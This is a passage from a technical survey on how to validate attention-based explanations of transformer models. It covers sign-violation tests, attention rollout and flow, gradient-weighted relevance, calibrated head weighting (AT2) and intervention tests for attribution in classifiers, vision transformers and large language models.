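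3. Count a violation if the score and ΔC have opposite signs.

For raw attention, a violation means that removing the most attended token made the model more confident. In one of the paper's examples, a model predicts that a review containing both "good service" and "horrible garbage" is negative. Raw attention gives both phrases positive scores, although only "horrible garbage" supports the prediction.

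They tested nine methods on nine datasets and averaged the results over three ways of removing a token. The transformers in the study answered questions about images, and the other models were mostly LSTM and convolutional text classifiers. The table gives the share of violations.

| Score | Other attention models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43% | 47% |
| Attention weight | 31% | 45% |
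| Weight × vector length | 24% | 42% |
| Gradient times input | 12% | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 10% | 42% |
| Weight × gradient of the weight | 7% | 29% |
| Attention rollout | – | 43% |
| Partial layer-wise relevance propagation | – | 46% |
| Relevance × gradient, over all layers | – | 27% |
| Weight × gradient, over all layers | – | 21% |

Every method produced some violations. In the transformers, raw attention was barely better than random scores, and correcting for length helped only a little. The best method still gave the wrong sign for about one input in five.

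Multiplying attention by the gradient helps through both the gradient's sign and its size, which Liu and colleagues tested separately. On Yelp reviews, raw attention had a violation rate of 31%. Using only the gradient's sign kept the same top token but allowed its score to be negative, and the rate fell to 16%. Using only the gradient's size kept all scores positive but often selected a different top token, and the rate fell to 15%. Using both reduced it to 2%. About half of the improvement over raw attention could therefore come from choosing a better token, without using the gradient's sign.

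Comprehensiveness and sufficiency did not reveal this problem. Explanations with many violations scored about as well on both measures as explanations with few, probably because the measures average over many tokens. The violation test, by contrast, is limited to one token per text. It also doesn't account for the size of the change, so a rise in confidence of 0.001 counts as much as one of 0.5. A validator should set a minimum change and report how many texts fall below it.

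Contribution weights, which Liu and colleagues' study predates, can also be negative. Their sign shows whether a token's vector points with or against the layer's output, not whether the token supports the prediction. In "a dull film", the contribution weight of "film" is slightly positive, but "film" counts against the negative prediction because it adds 0.24 to the first entry of the output, the only entry the classifier uses.

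### What happens after the attention layer

Kobayashi and colleagues' score and contribution weights both measure a token's effect only on the attention layer's output, a limitation that extends beyond the example of "film". In a transformer, a residual connection then adds this output to the vector already at that position. If the output has a length of 1 and the existing vector a length of 20, even a token with a contribution weight of 0.9 changes the result very little. Feed-forward layers transform the sum, and later attention layers may draw on it heavily or not at all.

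A validator can partly account for the later computation by replacing the direction of the layer's output with the gradient of the prediction with respect to that output. For "a dull film", this gives the same scores as gradient times input with the attention weights held fixed. These scores have the right signs for the probability of a positive review, but they have the same limitations as gradient times input.

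The corrections also don't account for earlier layers mixing information from different words, so even a perfect measurement of the contribution from the position of "dull" would not isolate the contribution of the word itself.

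## Combining layers with attention rollout and attention flow

A transformer's layers mix information between positions, so a large weight in a late layer shows which position a head attended to but doesn't show which input words the information came from. Tracing the information back to those words requires combining the layer's weights with those of every layer below it.

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two methods for combining attention weights across layers, attention rollout and attention flow. Both use only these weights and produce one score per input token. Sarpong and Commey count rollout as one of two attribution methods that have become standard for transformers.

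### Deriving rollout

Let V be a matrix of the vectors at all positions and W the layer's attention matrix, averaged over the heads. If we ignore how the layer transforms the vectors, attention and the residual connection together turn V into V + WV, which equals (W + I)V. Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each row of W + I sums to 2, so rollout halves it:

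A = 0.5W + 0.5I.

Half of each position's new vector thus counts as coming from the old vector at that position, and half from attention. Rollout then multiplies the matrices of successive layers, with the later layer on the left:

R₁ = A₁, and Rₗ = AₗRₗ₋₁ for each later layer *l*.

The token scores are the row of the final matrix for the position that makes the prediction. A token's score is the sum over all paths from that position down to the token, where each path contributes the product of the weights along it. Every row sums to 1, so each score is a share of the total.

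Suppose a text has three tokens, the model has two layers, and the prediction comes from position 1.

| Row | W | A |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, position 1 | (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) |
| Layer 1, position 2 | (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) |
| Layer 1, position 3 | (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | (0.15, 0.15, 0.70) |
| Layer 2, position 1 | (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | (0.55, 0.05, 0.40) |

The raw attention weights in layer 2 are clearly highest for token 3. In rollout, token 1 gets 0.55 · 0.60 + 0.05 · 0.05 + 0.40 · 0.15 = 0.3925. The three tokens score 0.3925, 0.27 and 0.3375, respectively. Token 1 ranks first mainly because the residual connections carry its information upward.

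A validator can also apply attention rollout to a single head. Abnar and Zuidema use that head's weights in its own layer and the combined weights of all heads in each layer below, because each layer mixes the outputs of its heads.

### Flow and its cost

Attention flow treats each entry of A as the capacity of a pipe. A token's score is the largest amount that can flow from the predicting position down to that token. No pipe can carry more than its capacity, and whatever enters an intermediate position must leave it.

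With two layers, each path has its own pipes, so it carries the smaller of its two pipes' capacities. Token 1 gets min(0.55, 0.60) + min(0.05, 0.05) + min(0.40, 0.15) = 0.75. Tokens 2 and 3 get 0.50 and 0.55. With more layers, paths share pipes, so finding the maximum flow requires a dedicated algorithm.

The flow scores sum to 1.8 because the calculation for each token assumes that no other token uses any of the capacity. Flow is therefore an upper limit on how much of a token's information could have come through, whereas rollout estimates how much did. Dividing the flow scores by 1.8 gives 0.42, 0.28 and 0.31.

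Flow often gives many tokens similar scores because each token's flow has two upper limits. One is the total capacity leaving the predicting position, which is 1. The other is the token's column sum in the first layer's A, and these sums average exactly 1 across tokens. In a deep model that spreads information widely, many tokens can come close to these limits. Abnar and Zuidema found that flow scores were spread over a set of tokens, while rollout scores were more focused.

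For a model with *d* layers and a text of *n* tokens, "Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" reports that rollout takes on the order of d · n² steps and flow d² · n⁴. Ignoring constant factors, a 12-layer model needs about 4,800 steps for rollout and 23 million for flow with 20 tokens, and about 3 million and 10 trillion with 512 tokens. The rollout figure assumes that the validator computes a single row, starting from the top layer. Multiplying whole matrices takes on the order of d · n³ steps.

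### Abnar and Zuidema's tests

The model was a transformer encoder with 6 layers of 8 heads, trained to read a sentence up to its verb and predict whether the verb is singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the verb must agree with "key", not with the nearer noun "cabinets". The model predicted from a classification token and was 96% accurate.

They used two reference scores, an input gradient and blank-out. Blank-out is a form of leave-one-out that replaces a token with the unknown-word token and uses the probability of the correct class. The table gives the average Spearman's ρ between each reference score and the attention scores on 2,000 test sentences.

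| Layer | Raw, blank-out | Rollout, blank-out | Flow, blank-out | Raw, gradient | Rollout, gradient | Flow, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 | −0.06 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| 4 | −0.09 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

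In the last layer, rollout and flow track blank-out far better than raw attention does. This is good evidence that a last-layer heatmap misrepresents this model and that combining layers helps. Abnar and Zuidema concluded that flow is more reliable than rollout. The gradient results support this, but on blank-out the two methods are tied by the last layer.

Raw attention in the first layer, before any mixing has occurred, did about as well as rollout over all six layers (0.69 against 0.71). Above layer 3, the raw weights were almost uniform in the examples shown, so the lower layers' weights may account for much of what rollout recovered. Validation should include first-layer attention as a control.

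The first row of the table also shows that the classification token can distort the correlation. In layer 1, rollout differs from raw attention only by the residual share, which raises the classification token's score and halves the scores of all other tokens. The order of the other tokens stays the same, so the fall from 0.69 to 0.32 must come from the change in the classification token's rank. Researchers should remove such special tokens before computing a correlation.

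Rollout and flow scores don't show which answer a word supports. In one example, the model correctly predicted a singular verb for a sentence beginning "the article on" and ending in "large systems". Both methods gave high scores to "article" and "systems", although "article" supports a singular verb and "systems" a plural one.

The success of rollout and flow on verb agreement did not carry over to DistilBERT fine-tuned on film-review sentences. On 100 sentences, the last layer's correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, with standard deviations of about 0.2. Correlations between unrelated rankings of 19 tokens, the average sentence length in this dataset, would vary about as much by chance. The differences between the three methods are too small to establish with 100 sentences. The low correlations do not prove that rollout was wrong, because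 Neely and colleagues found that unrelated attribution methods hardly agree with each other on DistilBERT either.

### The equal residual share

Rollout gives the residual connection half the weight in every layer, regardless of the vectors' lengths. Changing that weight in the three-token example changes which token ranks first.

| Residual share | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
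| 0 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

The residual connection's actual share differs from the one half that rollout assumes, and it varies between layers. After BERT's first layer, rollout would attribute at least 50% of each vector to the token at that position, while Brunner and colleagues' gradient-based estimate had a median of 30.6%. If the existing vector is 20 times as long as the attention output, the residual share should be around 0.95. A validator can measure the two lengths in each layer and calculate the share from them, or at least repeat rollout with shares from 0.2 to 0.8 and discard any ranking that changes.

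*Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (Erel, Dünkel and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason to worry less about the identity matrix's share. It treats an attention matrix as a Markov chain, a process that jumps at random from token to token, with the attention weights as the jump probabilities. Adding the identity matrix makes the process stay put more often but does not change its steady state, the fraction of time it eventually spends on each token. However, that result is about applying one matrix repeatedly, while rollout applies each layer's matrix once. The share then matters a great deal, as the example shows.

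### Averaged heads

Averaging the heads gives each one the same influence. If one head puts 0.9 of its weight on a separator token and adds almost nothing to the output, while another puts 0.9 on "dull" and determines the prediction, the average gives both tokens about 0.45. Erel and colleagues point out that if each head is treated as a Markov chain, averaging mixes the chains in equal parts, which is reasonable only if they are not very different.

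Erel and colleagues suggest weighting each head by the second-largest eigenvalue of its attention matrix. This eigenvalue is higher when the Markov chain defined by the matrix settles slowly, which happens when groups of tokens attend mainly to one another. It is very small for random matrices, so they expect it to be larger for informative heads. They found that the weighting improved image segmentation. But the eigenvalue measures how structured a head's attention is, and a head can have highly structured attention without affecting the prediction.

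TokenRank scores tokens by the steady state of a single attention matrix. Like Google's PageRank, it gives more weight to attention from tokens that themselves receive a lot of attention. It adds a small probability of jumping to a random token, which guarantees a unique steady state. A masking test on 5,000 photographs blocked attention to the highest-ranked image patches and measured the area under the accuracy curve, where a smaller area means a better ranking.

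| Ranking | ViT | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| TokenRank | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Total attention received | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| Classification token's attention | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| Random | 0.79 | 0.89 |

TokenRank accounts for indirect attention within one layer. Its gain over adding up the attention each patch receives was negligible for ViT (vision transformer) and moderate for DINOv2, two families of image models that process a picture as a sequence of patches. TokenRank's steady state describes applying the same attention matrix repeatedly, which the model never does. The method also does not trace attention across layers, so it complements rollout rather than replacing it.

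### Value vectors and feed-forward layers

Rollout counts a weight of 0.8 as 80% of what attention contributes, even when the vector it multiplies has nearly zero length. Suppose that in layer 2 of the example, the value vector at position 3 has length 0.1, and the other value vectors and the residual vector have length 1. Weighting by length changes the layer's row from (0.55, 0.05, 0.40) to (0.86, 0.08, 0.06). The rollout scores then change from (0.39, 0.27, 0.34) to (0.53, 0.34, 0.13), and token 3 drops from second place to last.

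Value-aware rollouts make this kind of correction in every layer before multiplying. ALTI, the method from *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, replaces the attention weights with scores computed from the vectors that the attention block adds. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes these scores as accounting for the residual connection and layer normalization, which rescales the vectors. GlobEnc uses the lengths of the transformed vectors and also accounts for residual connections and layer normalization. Both methods replace the fixed residual share with a measured one. Contribution weights could serve the same purpose, but their negative values would make the products harder to interpret as shares.

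These methods still combine the layers by multiplication, which treats everything between the attention steps as linear. A feed-forward layer can amplify one word's contribution to a vector and erase another's, even though it doesn't move information between positions. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, a 2026 review, lists nonlinear transformations among the things rollout ignores. It also lists residual paths, but rollout does include those, giving them a fixed share.

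### One map for every output class

Like raw attention, rollout gives a photograph of a dog and a cat one map, whichever animal the validator asks about.

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, addressed this with gradients. For each layer and head, they compute the gradient of the chosen class's score with respect to the attention weights, and a relevance score R for each weight. They obtain R by layer-wise relevance propagation through all the layers, including the feed-forward ones. They then replace A with

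Ā = I + mean over heads of (∇W ⊙ R)⁺,

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries and ⁺ sets negative values to zero. The rest is rollout, with the matrices multiplied across layers. They number the layers from the output down, so the factors in their formula appear in the opposite order to a count from the input.

The gradient also fixes the problem of averaging all heads equally, because it gives little influence to heads that do not affect the class. A simpler later version leaves out the relevance propagation and multiplies each attention weight by its own gradient. *DEX-AR* (2026) formulates this version for models that generate text about images, with a separate gradient for each generated token. Because both versions discard negative values, neither can show which words counted against the class.

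The method was tested with a vision transformer on 50,000 photographs by masking pixels and measuring the area under the resulting accuracy curve. The last column shows how well the map overlaps with outlines that people drew around the objects.

| Method | Highest-scored pixels masked first (lower is better) | Lowest-scored masked first (higher is better) | Overlap with the object |
|---|---|---|---|
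| Last-layer attention | 24.0 | 45.6 | 46.4 |
| Rollout | 20.1 | 53.1 | 55.4 |
| Gradient-weighted relevance, last layer only | 18.0 | 52.4 | 59.9 |
| Gradient-weighted relevance, all layers | 17.0 | 54.2 | 62.0 |

Rollout beat last-layer attention on every measure, and gradient-weighted relevance beat rollout. But the last layer alone, when weighted by gradients and relevance, beat rollout over all layers on two of the three measures. Most of the improvement therefore came from better weights, and a smaller part from combining layers. Gradient-weighted relevance methods also did much better than rollout in Liu and colleagues' sign test.

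In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested how much of gradient-weighted rollout's advantage comes from knowing the class. They used a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant, and blocked attention to the highest-ranked patches of 116 test scans. The area under the confidence curve, where lower is better, was 0.512 for a random order, 0.413 for rollout and 0.407 for last-layer attention, so combining layers made no measurable difference. Gradient-weighted rollout for the predicted class scored 0.336, but when they averaged its maps over the three classes, the score rose back to 0.409.

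This suggests that the gradients helped by selecting evidence for one class, not by tracing information better. The comparison is imperfect because the averaged version also used absolute gradients instead of positive ones. Adding gradients also did not always help. GMAR, another gradient-weighted rollout, scored 0.412 or 0.445 in what appears to be the same test, depending on which of the paper's tables is used. The classifier was only 57% accurate, so the results may not hold for stronger models.

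### Causal masks and generative models

Abnar and Zuidema developed their methods for encoders, in which every position can attend to every other. A generative model's causal mask hides later positions, so the first position can attend only to itself, and any share that reaches it stays there in all lower layers.

The effect grows with depth. With three tokens and 12 layers in which every position divides its attention equally among the positions it can see, rollout from the third position gives the tokens 0.94, 0.05 and 0.01, even though no layer gives the first token extra weight. Attention sinks make this worse. If every later position gave the first token 71% of its attention, the average that Cunningham and Muça Cirone measured in LLaMA-3.1-8B, rollout over 12 layers would give that token more than 99%. TokenRank has the same problem, because without random jumps the steady state of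 a causal attention matrix puts all the weight on the first token.

Abnar and Zuidema advise normalizing for the number of positions each token can influence. One way is to divide each token's score by the score it would get if every position attended equally to all the positions the mask allows. This corrects for the mask but not for an attention sink, which the validator has to handle separately.

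In *ATMAN*, Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023) tested rollout on two generative models with about 6 billion parameters. One answered questions about a passage, and the other, which also accepts images, named the object in a photograph. To adapt rollout, they appended the answer to the prompt and collected attention only from the answer's positions. They left out attention flow because it was too slow. Their own method, AtMan, weakens the attention scores of one token at a time in all layers and measures how much less likely the answer becomes. It needs a forward pass for each token but no gradients.

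The measure was the share of each map's total score that fell on the annotated answer or object.

| Method | Question answering | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 23.1 | 43.6 |
| Chefer and colleagues' method | 72.7 | 58.3 |
| AtMan | 73.7 | 65.5 |

The objects covered 56% of the image on average, so a map with the same score everywhere would get about 56. Rollout scored below that, and the other methods scored not far above it. In question answering, the annotated answers made up about 2% of the passage, so rollout's 23.1 is well above chance, though far below the other methods' scores. All these scores measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

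Deiseroth and colleagues also found large artifacts on the last two image patches, not on the first ones, where the theory predicts them. They suggested the causal mask as a possible cause. A validator should look for unusual scores at both ends of the input.

Yuan and colleagues measured faithfulness more directly on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reasons in text about images. They removed input tokens in ranked order and recorded the likelihood of the model's original response. When they ranked image and text tokens together, rollout's area under the curve averaged 0.29 over six benchmarks (lower is better). On five of the six, rollout was the worst or second-worst of eight methods. But when they ranked only image patches and restored them to an empty image, rollout beat the six other existing methods on two benchmarks. Rollout apparently ranks image patches against each other better than it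 ranks them against text tokens.

Their own method, VTRACE, averaged 0.18. It scores each pair of tokens by the vectors that attention adds, then sums over all paths through the generated text. Without the sum over paths, its score worsened from 0.187 to 0.273 in a separate comparison. So following indirect paths can help a lot when the weights along them are good. FlowTracer, another 2026 method, builds on attention flow by favoring connections that lead to the answer, and averaged 0.25.

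### An audit on industrial images

The most favorable recent evidence for rollout comes from a May 2026 audit, *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) trained a small 12-layer vision transformer to recognize nine defect patterns on maps of semiconductor wafers. They set the highest-ranked pixels to zero and measured the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better. They repeated the test with a pretrained transformer on MVTec AD, a set of photographs of defective products.

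| Ranking for the vision transformer | Wafer maps | Product photographs |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.093 | 0.656 |
| Rollout | 0.211 | 0.770 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.367 | 0.857 |
| Random | 0.480 | – |
| Grad-CAM | 0.492 | – |

Grad-CAM multiplies a layer's activations by the gradients for a class. RISE hides random parts of the image 4,000 times and scores each pixel by the model's average confidence when the pixel is visible. The wafer results for rollout and last-layer attention are averages over three training seeds. The results for the random order and RISE come from one seed, in which rollout scored 0.221.

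On the wafer maps, rollout did much better than last-layer attention and a random order for all three seeds. RISE did even better, but it has the same built-in advantage in masking tests as LIME.

The size of rollout's advantage depends on how the test removes pixels. Zero is the background value on a wafer map, so zeroing a pixel is a natural way to remove a defect. When Jia and colleagues blurred the pixels instead, rollout's score rose from 0.221 to 0.693, and the transformer with rollout fell from first to third among four image models. The other three models used Grad-CAM. Because the comparison used only one explanation method per model, it does not show whether rollout was still the best choice for the transformer. Blurring may also leave part of a defect visible.

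On the product photographs, the transformer with rollout had the worst deletion score of the four pairs, but its maps overlapped most with the annotated defects (0.244, compared with 0.10 to 0.14 for the Grad-CAM maps). An inspector judging the maps by eye would have preferred the least faithful one. Jia and colleagues recommend rollout as the default for vision transformers with a classification token, along with an audit of each model. The audit matters more than the default because rollout performed so differently on their two datasets.

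### When rollout is a reasonable choice

Rollout suits an encoder that predicts from a classification token, when the validator wants a quick view of how attention could have carried information from the input to that token. It needs a single forward pass and no gradients, which is useful when memory is limited or a system has to show maps immediately. Flow takes longer to compute and is worth the extra time only for short texts.

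To explain why a model chose one class over another, a validator needs a class-specific score, such as Chefer and colleagues', instead of rollout. Rollout is a poor choice for generative models unless the validator has corrected for the mask and the sinks. It isn't defined for some architectures, such as Swin, a vision transformer that computes attention within small windows and has no classification token, so there is no single row to read off.

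Before treating a rollout map as an explanation, the validator should run a masking test that compares rollout with four controls on the same inputs: a random order, last-layer attention, first-layer attention and a gradient score. If rollout does no better than first-layer attention, multiplying attention across layers has added nothing. The test should use at least two ways of removing tokens, because the audit's ranking of models changed depending on what replaced the removed tokens. If the map highlights two words that could support opposite answers, such as "article" and "systems", removing each word separately shows which way it pushed the prediction.

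## Applying the tests to large language models

A classifier makes one prediction from a short text, so a validator knows which output to explain and can feasibly do hundreds of masked runs. A large language model answering a question from a long prompt makes a new prediction for every token it writes, and each prediction depends on the prompt and the answer so far. The validator has to choose which output to explain, what unit to mask and how to combine many attention heads (1,024 in Llama-3.1-8B), and these choices can determine the test's result.

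### Scoring a whole answer

The usual output to explain is the log-probability of the answer the model originally gave. If X is the prompt and Y the answer, with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, then

log p(Y | X) = Σ log p(yₜ | X, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

The validator runs one forward pass over the masked prompt and the original answer, rather than having the model generate a new answer. This pass gives the probability of each token in the original answer, and the effect of masking is how much the sum of these probabilities falls.

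Suppose the model answers "It reopened in 1987", and masking a passage lowers the probability of "1987" from 0.9 to 0.01 without affecting the other words. If each word is one token, the answer's log-probability falls by ln(0.9/0.01) = 4.5. Averaging over the four tokens would give a drop of only 1.1, because the probabilities of the other three don't change.

In long answers, the sum can mislead in the other direction. If masking makes each of 100 tokens 5% less likely, the answer's log-probability falls by 5.1, although no single token has become much less likely. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, therefore scored each sentence of an answer separately.

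An answer's log-probability can also fall because the model now prefers a different wording of the same fact. For short factual answers, the validator should have the model write a new answer from the masked prompt and check whether the fact has changed. The difference between two answers' log-probabilities is a better measure for explaining why the model gave one instead of the other.

### Text the model has already written

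Earlier parts of an answer can carry information from the prompt. If a model writes "The second passage gives 1987" and then concludes "1987", masking the second passage may hardly affect the conclusion, because the model can copy the year from its own text. The attention weights for the conclusion may also be high on the model's own text and low on the passage.

One solution is to score everything the model wrote. Another is to test first which of the model's earlier sentences the conclusion depended on, and then which passages those sentences depended on. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did the first step for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B by treating the sentences of its reasoning as sources for its final response.

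*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) links the attributions of successive generated tokens into a graph. The paper tested graphs based on each of five attribution methods, using two datasets. The graphs gave more faithful scores than direct attribution in all 40 tests, by 11% on average. The average gain on mathematical problems was 16%.

### Masking passages

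Leave-one-out takes 2,001 runs for a prompt of 2,000 tokens, but only six if the prompt has five passages and the validator masks one whole passage at a time. Testing every combination of the five passages takes 32 runs and also reveals passages that can replace one another. With many more passages, the validator has to sample the combinations. If a passage matters, a second round can mask its sentences one at a time.

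Passages are also easier to remove cleanly than individual words, because deleting one of five passages still leaves an ordinary prompt. If the validator blocks attention to a passage instead of deleting it, the block must apply to every later position in every layer, or the passage's content will still reach the answer through other passages.

To compare a heatmap with these results, the validator has to turn token weights into passage scores. Summing the weights favors long passages, and averaging them can hide one decisive sentence, so it is worth dropping any attention sink and then reporting both scores.

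### When the model already knows the answer

Masking a passage may have no effect because the model learned the same fact in training. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, studied this by fine-tuning three models on a collection of cybersecurity documents. They then asked questions with six passages in the prompt, three from that collection and three from documents not used in fine-tuning. Four attribution methods ranked the passages for each model before and after fine-tuning. The agreement between the two rankings was only 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. When the scores were used to identify which passages came from the fine-tuning documents, the best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

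Whether such scores are unfaithful, as Trinh and colleagues call them, depends on what they are taken to measure. If the fine-tuned model would give the same answer without a passage, a score near zero correctly indicates that the answer did not depend on it. The score is misleading only if it is read as meaning that the passage does not support the answer. Fine-tuning also changes the model, so even a faithful method could rank the passages differently afterward.

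A validator should also run the question without any passages. If the answer's log-probability hardly changes, masking cannot show which passage the heatmap should have highlighted, and the validator should leave that question out of the test or report it separately.

### Calibrating attention against masking

Masking shows which sources mattered but takes many runs per answer. Attention weights take almost none, but averaging them over all heads treats every head as equally informative. Cohen-Wang and colleagues combined the two in a method called AT2, which learns from masked runs how much each head should count. The score of a source *s*, such as a token or a passage, is

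score(s) = Σ θₕ aₕ(s),

where the sum runs over all heads in all layers. Here aₕ(s) is the attention that head *h* gives to the source's tokens, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and θₕ is the head's learned coefficient.

Suppose one head gives two passages weights of 0.6 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.5. The plain averages are 0.35 and 0.30, so the first passage ranks higher. If the heads instead have coefficients of 0.1 and 0.9, the weighted sums are 0.15 and 0.46, and the second passage ranks higher.

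The training procedure was:

1. Collect 2,000 prompts and the model's answers to them.
2. For each prompt, make 32 masked versions by blocking attention to a random half of the source tokens.
3. Record the probability of each answer sentence under each masked version.
4. Start with equal coefficients and adjust them until the summed scores of the remaining tokens correlate as closely as possible with the recorded probabilities, converted to log-odds.

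AT2 was compared with plain average attention, the size of the gradient, and a linear model fitted separately to each answer using 32 to 256 masked runs. The linear model has an advantage because it learns from masked versions of the prompt it explains. The tests covered summarization and question answering with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, and the reasoning model's use of its own reasoning, with 400 examples per dataset.

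One measure was the fall in log-probability after removing the five highest-scored sources. The other, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), tests the scores of all sources. To compute it, one removes random sets of sources, predicts each result by adding up the scores of the sources that remain, and takes Spearman's ρ between the predictions and the measured probabilities.

AT2 beat average attention and gradients throughout, and did about as well as separate linear models fitted to many masked runs. This held even for Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly. The paper shows these results as plots without exact values. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, and those learned with tokens as sources also worked when the sources were sentences.

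Once trained, AT2 needs little compute per answer. Software for long prompts often does not store attention weights, but even when AT2 had to recompute them, it took less than half the time of one forward pass. Fitting a separate linear model of similar quality for each answer takes at least 32 passes. Training AT2 takes 64,000 passes, so it uses less compute overall only after about 2,000 answers. For someone who wants to check 50 answers, masking parts of the prompt directly takes less compute and is more reliable.

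### Why calibration does not vindicate raw weights

AT2's success shows that attention weights contain information about the effect of removing a source, but an ordinary heatmap may not display that information. Simply averaging the same weights from the same heads did worse, so AT2's improvement came from the coefficients it learned by masking.

The coefficients also do not show how the model works. A head whose weights predict the effect of removing a passage would get a large coefficient whether it copies from that passage itself or only attends to the same places as another head that does the copying.

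Cohen-Wang and colleagues also point out a limitation of adding up the sources' separate effects: the score cannot represent two passages that matter only together or that can replace each other. Another limitation they note is that attention doesn't distinguish between possible next tokens, just as it doesn't between a classifier's classes. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it will probably attend to evidence for both.

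They also used AT2 to remove less important passages from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining two passages found among many distractors. This improved the model's answers more than removing passages using average attention or linear models fitted to 32 masked runs. This shows that the scores are useful, but a search engine with no information about the model could also improve answers by removing irrelevant passages.

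*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses the same kind of features for a model that reasons about images, but takes them only from examples with correct final answers. A score calibrated this way may be less reliable for wrong answers, which developers often want to explain. A validator should check calibrated scores on new prompts, including some that the model answers incorrectly.

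### Choosing heads

In a model with a thousand attention heads, there is nearly always one whose map looks right. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give an example where Phi-3.5-mini answers a question about a player's shortest field goal. One head attends strongly to the three distances mentioned in the answer, while two others attend to seemingly unrelated words. The first head's map is more plausible, but only an intervention can show whether that head affected the answer.

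In *Deneb-Vritra* (November 2026), Khan, P and Shaik compared heads' attention with the effect of removing those heads in Laya, an encoder with 421 million parameters, 28 layers and 16 heads per layer. Laya chooses among options that each have a name and a description, and does not write text. On synthetic questions, the researchers moved the names onto the wrong descriptions. In a sample of 320 questions, a fine-tuned version of Laya followed the misplaced name 66.9% of the time.

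For each of the 448 heads, the study measured attention to the option names from the positions where the model's scores are read. It then replaced the head's output with its average and measured how much the misleading name's lead shrank. Spearman's ρ between attention and this effect was 0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.11. For layers, the study blocked attention to the names in 13 windows of four layers and measured how much less often the model followed the misleading name. Across these windows, ρ between attention and the effect was 0.73.

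So attention seems to have been a fair guide to which layers mattered and useless for telling which heads did, but the two figures come from different experiments. Blocking removes exactly the connections whose weights were measured, while replacing a head's output removes everything the head does. The windows also overlap, so they provide fewer than 13 independent observations, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge.

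Noise among unimportant heads may have lowered the figure for heads, since only 21 of them changed the lead by more than one unit of raw score. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) report a large drop of this kind. They compared their own head scores with measured effects for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, and ρ was 0.905 among the heads with a real effect but 0.39 over all heads. A validator should report ρ both for all heads and for those with a real effect.

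Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, warn that heads that do the same job can hide each other's importance, as redundant words can. In Laya, blocking attention to the names in layers 14 to 17 reduced name-following from 66.9% to 16.2%, while no single head changed it by more than 8.8 points. Kadem and Zheng also note that setting a head's output to zero is more likely to put the model in a state that never occurs normally than replacing the output with its average.

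In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (October 2026), Li, Khargonekar and Shen selected heads by their joint effect instead of their attention. They gave Pythia-410M, which has 384 heads, prompts containing 200 copies of the letters B and C in varying proportions, and measured how the proportions changed the model's preference between two answer words. They then searched for small sets of heads that shrank this change when removed and reproduced it when given their average outputs from the opposite proportion. Sets of 1 to 12 heads accounted for 65.5–91.6% of the change when removed.

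To test whether such heads matter for ordinary language, the model was given sixteen short reports and asked which of two states more of them supported. Removing eight heads chosen using only letter prompts lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random sets of heads from the same layers. This is good evidence that the heads influence how the model uses evidence, but it doesn't show which report a given answer depended on. Which heads mattered also varied with the order of the letters, so heads chosen on prompts where the evidence comes first may not be the ones that matter when it comes last.

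A validator who selects heads for a heatmap should choose them by their effects measured on separate prompts and test the selected set as a whole.

### Attention against other attribution methods

Published scores for language models come from two kinds of method. Some methods rank the tokens or passages of the prompt, so they can be compared with an attention heatmap. Others rank internal components such as heads and neurons.

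Jantsch and colleagues compared methods for ranking input tokens in Llama-3.1-8B. They set the highest-ranked tokens' vectors to zero and measured the probability of the correct next token, then kept only those tokens and measured it again. The table shows the area under the second curve minus the area under the first, so higher is better. Their own method, LTP, sends a vector for the target word backward through the model, following both the content that attention passes on and the computation of the attention weights.

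| Method | Factual statements | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Last-layer attention | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Attention averaged over the model | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Gradient times input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
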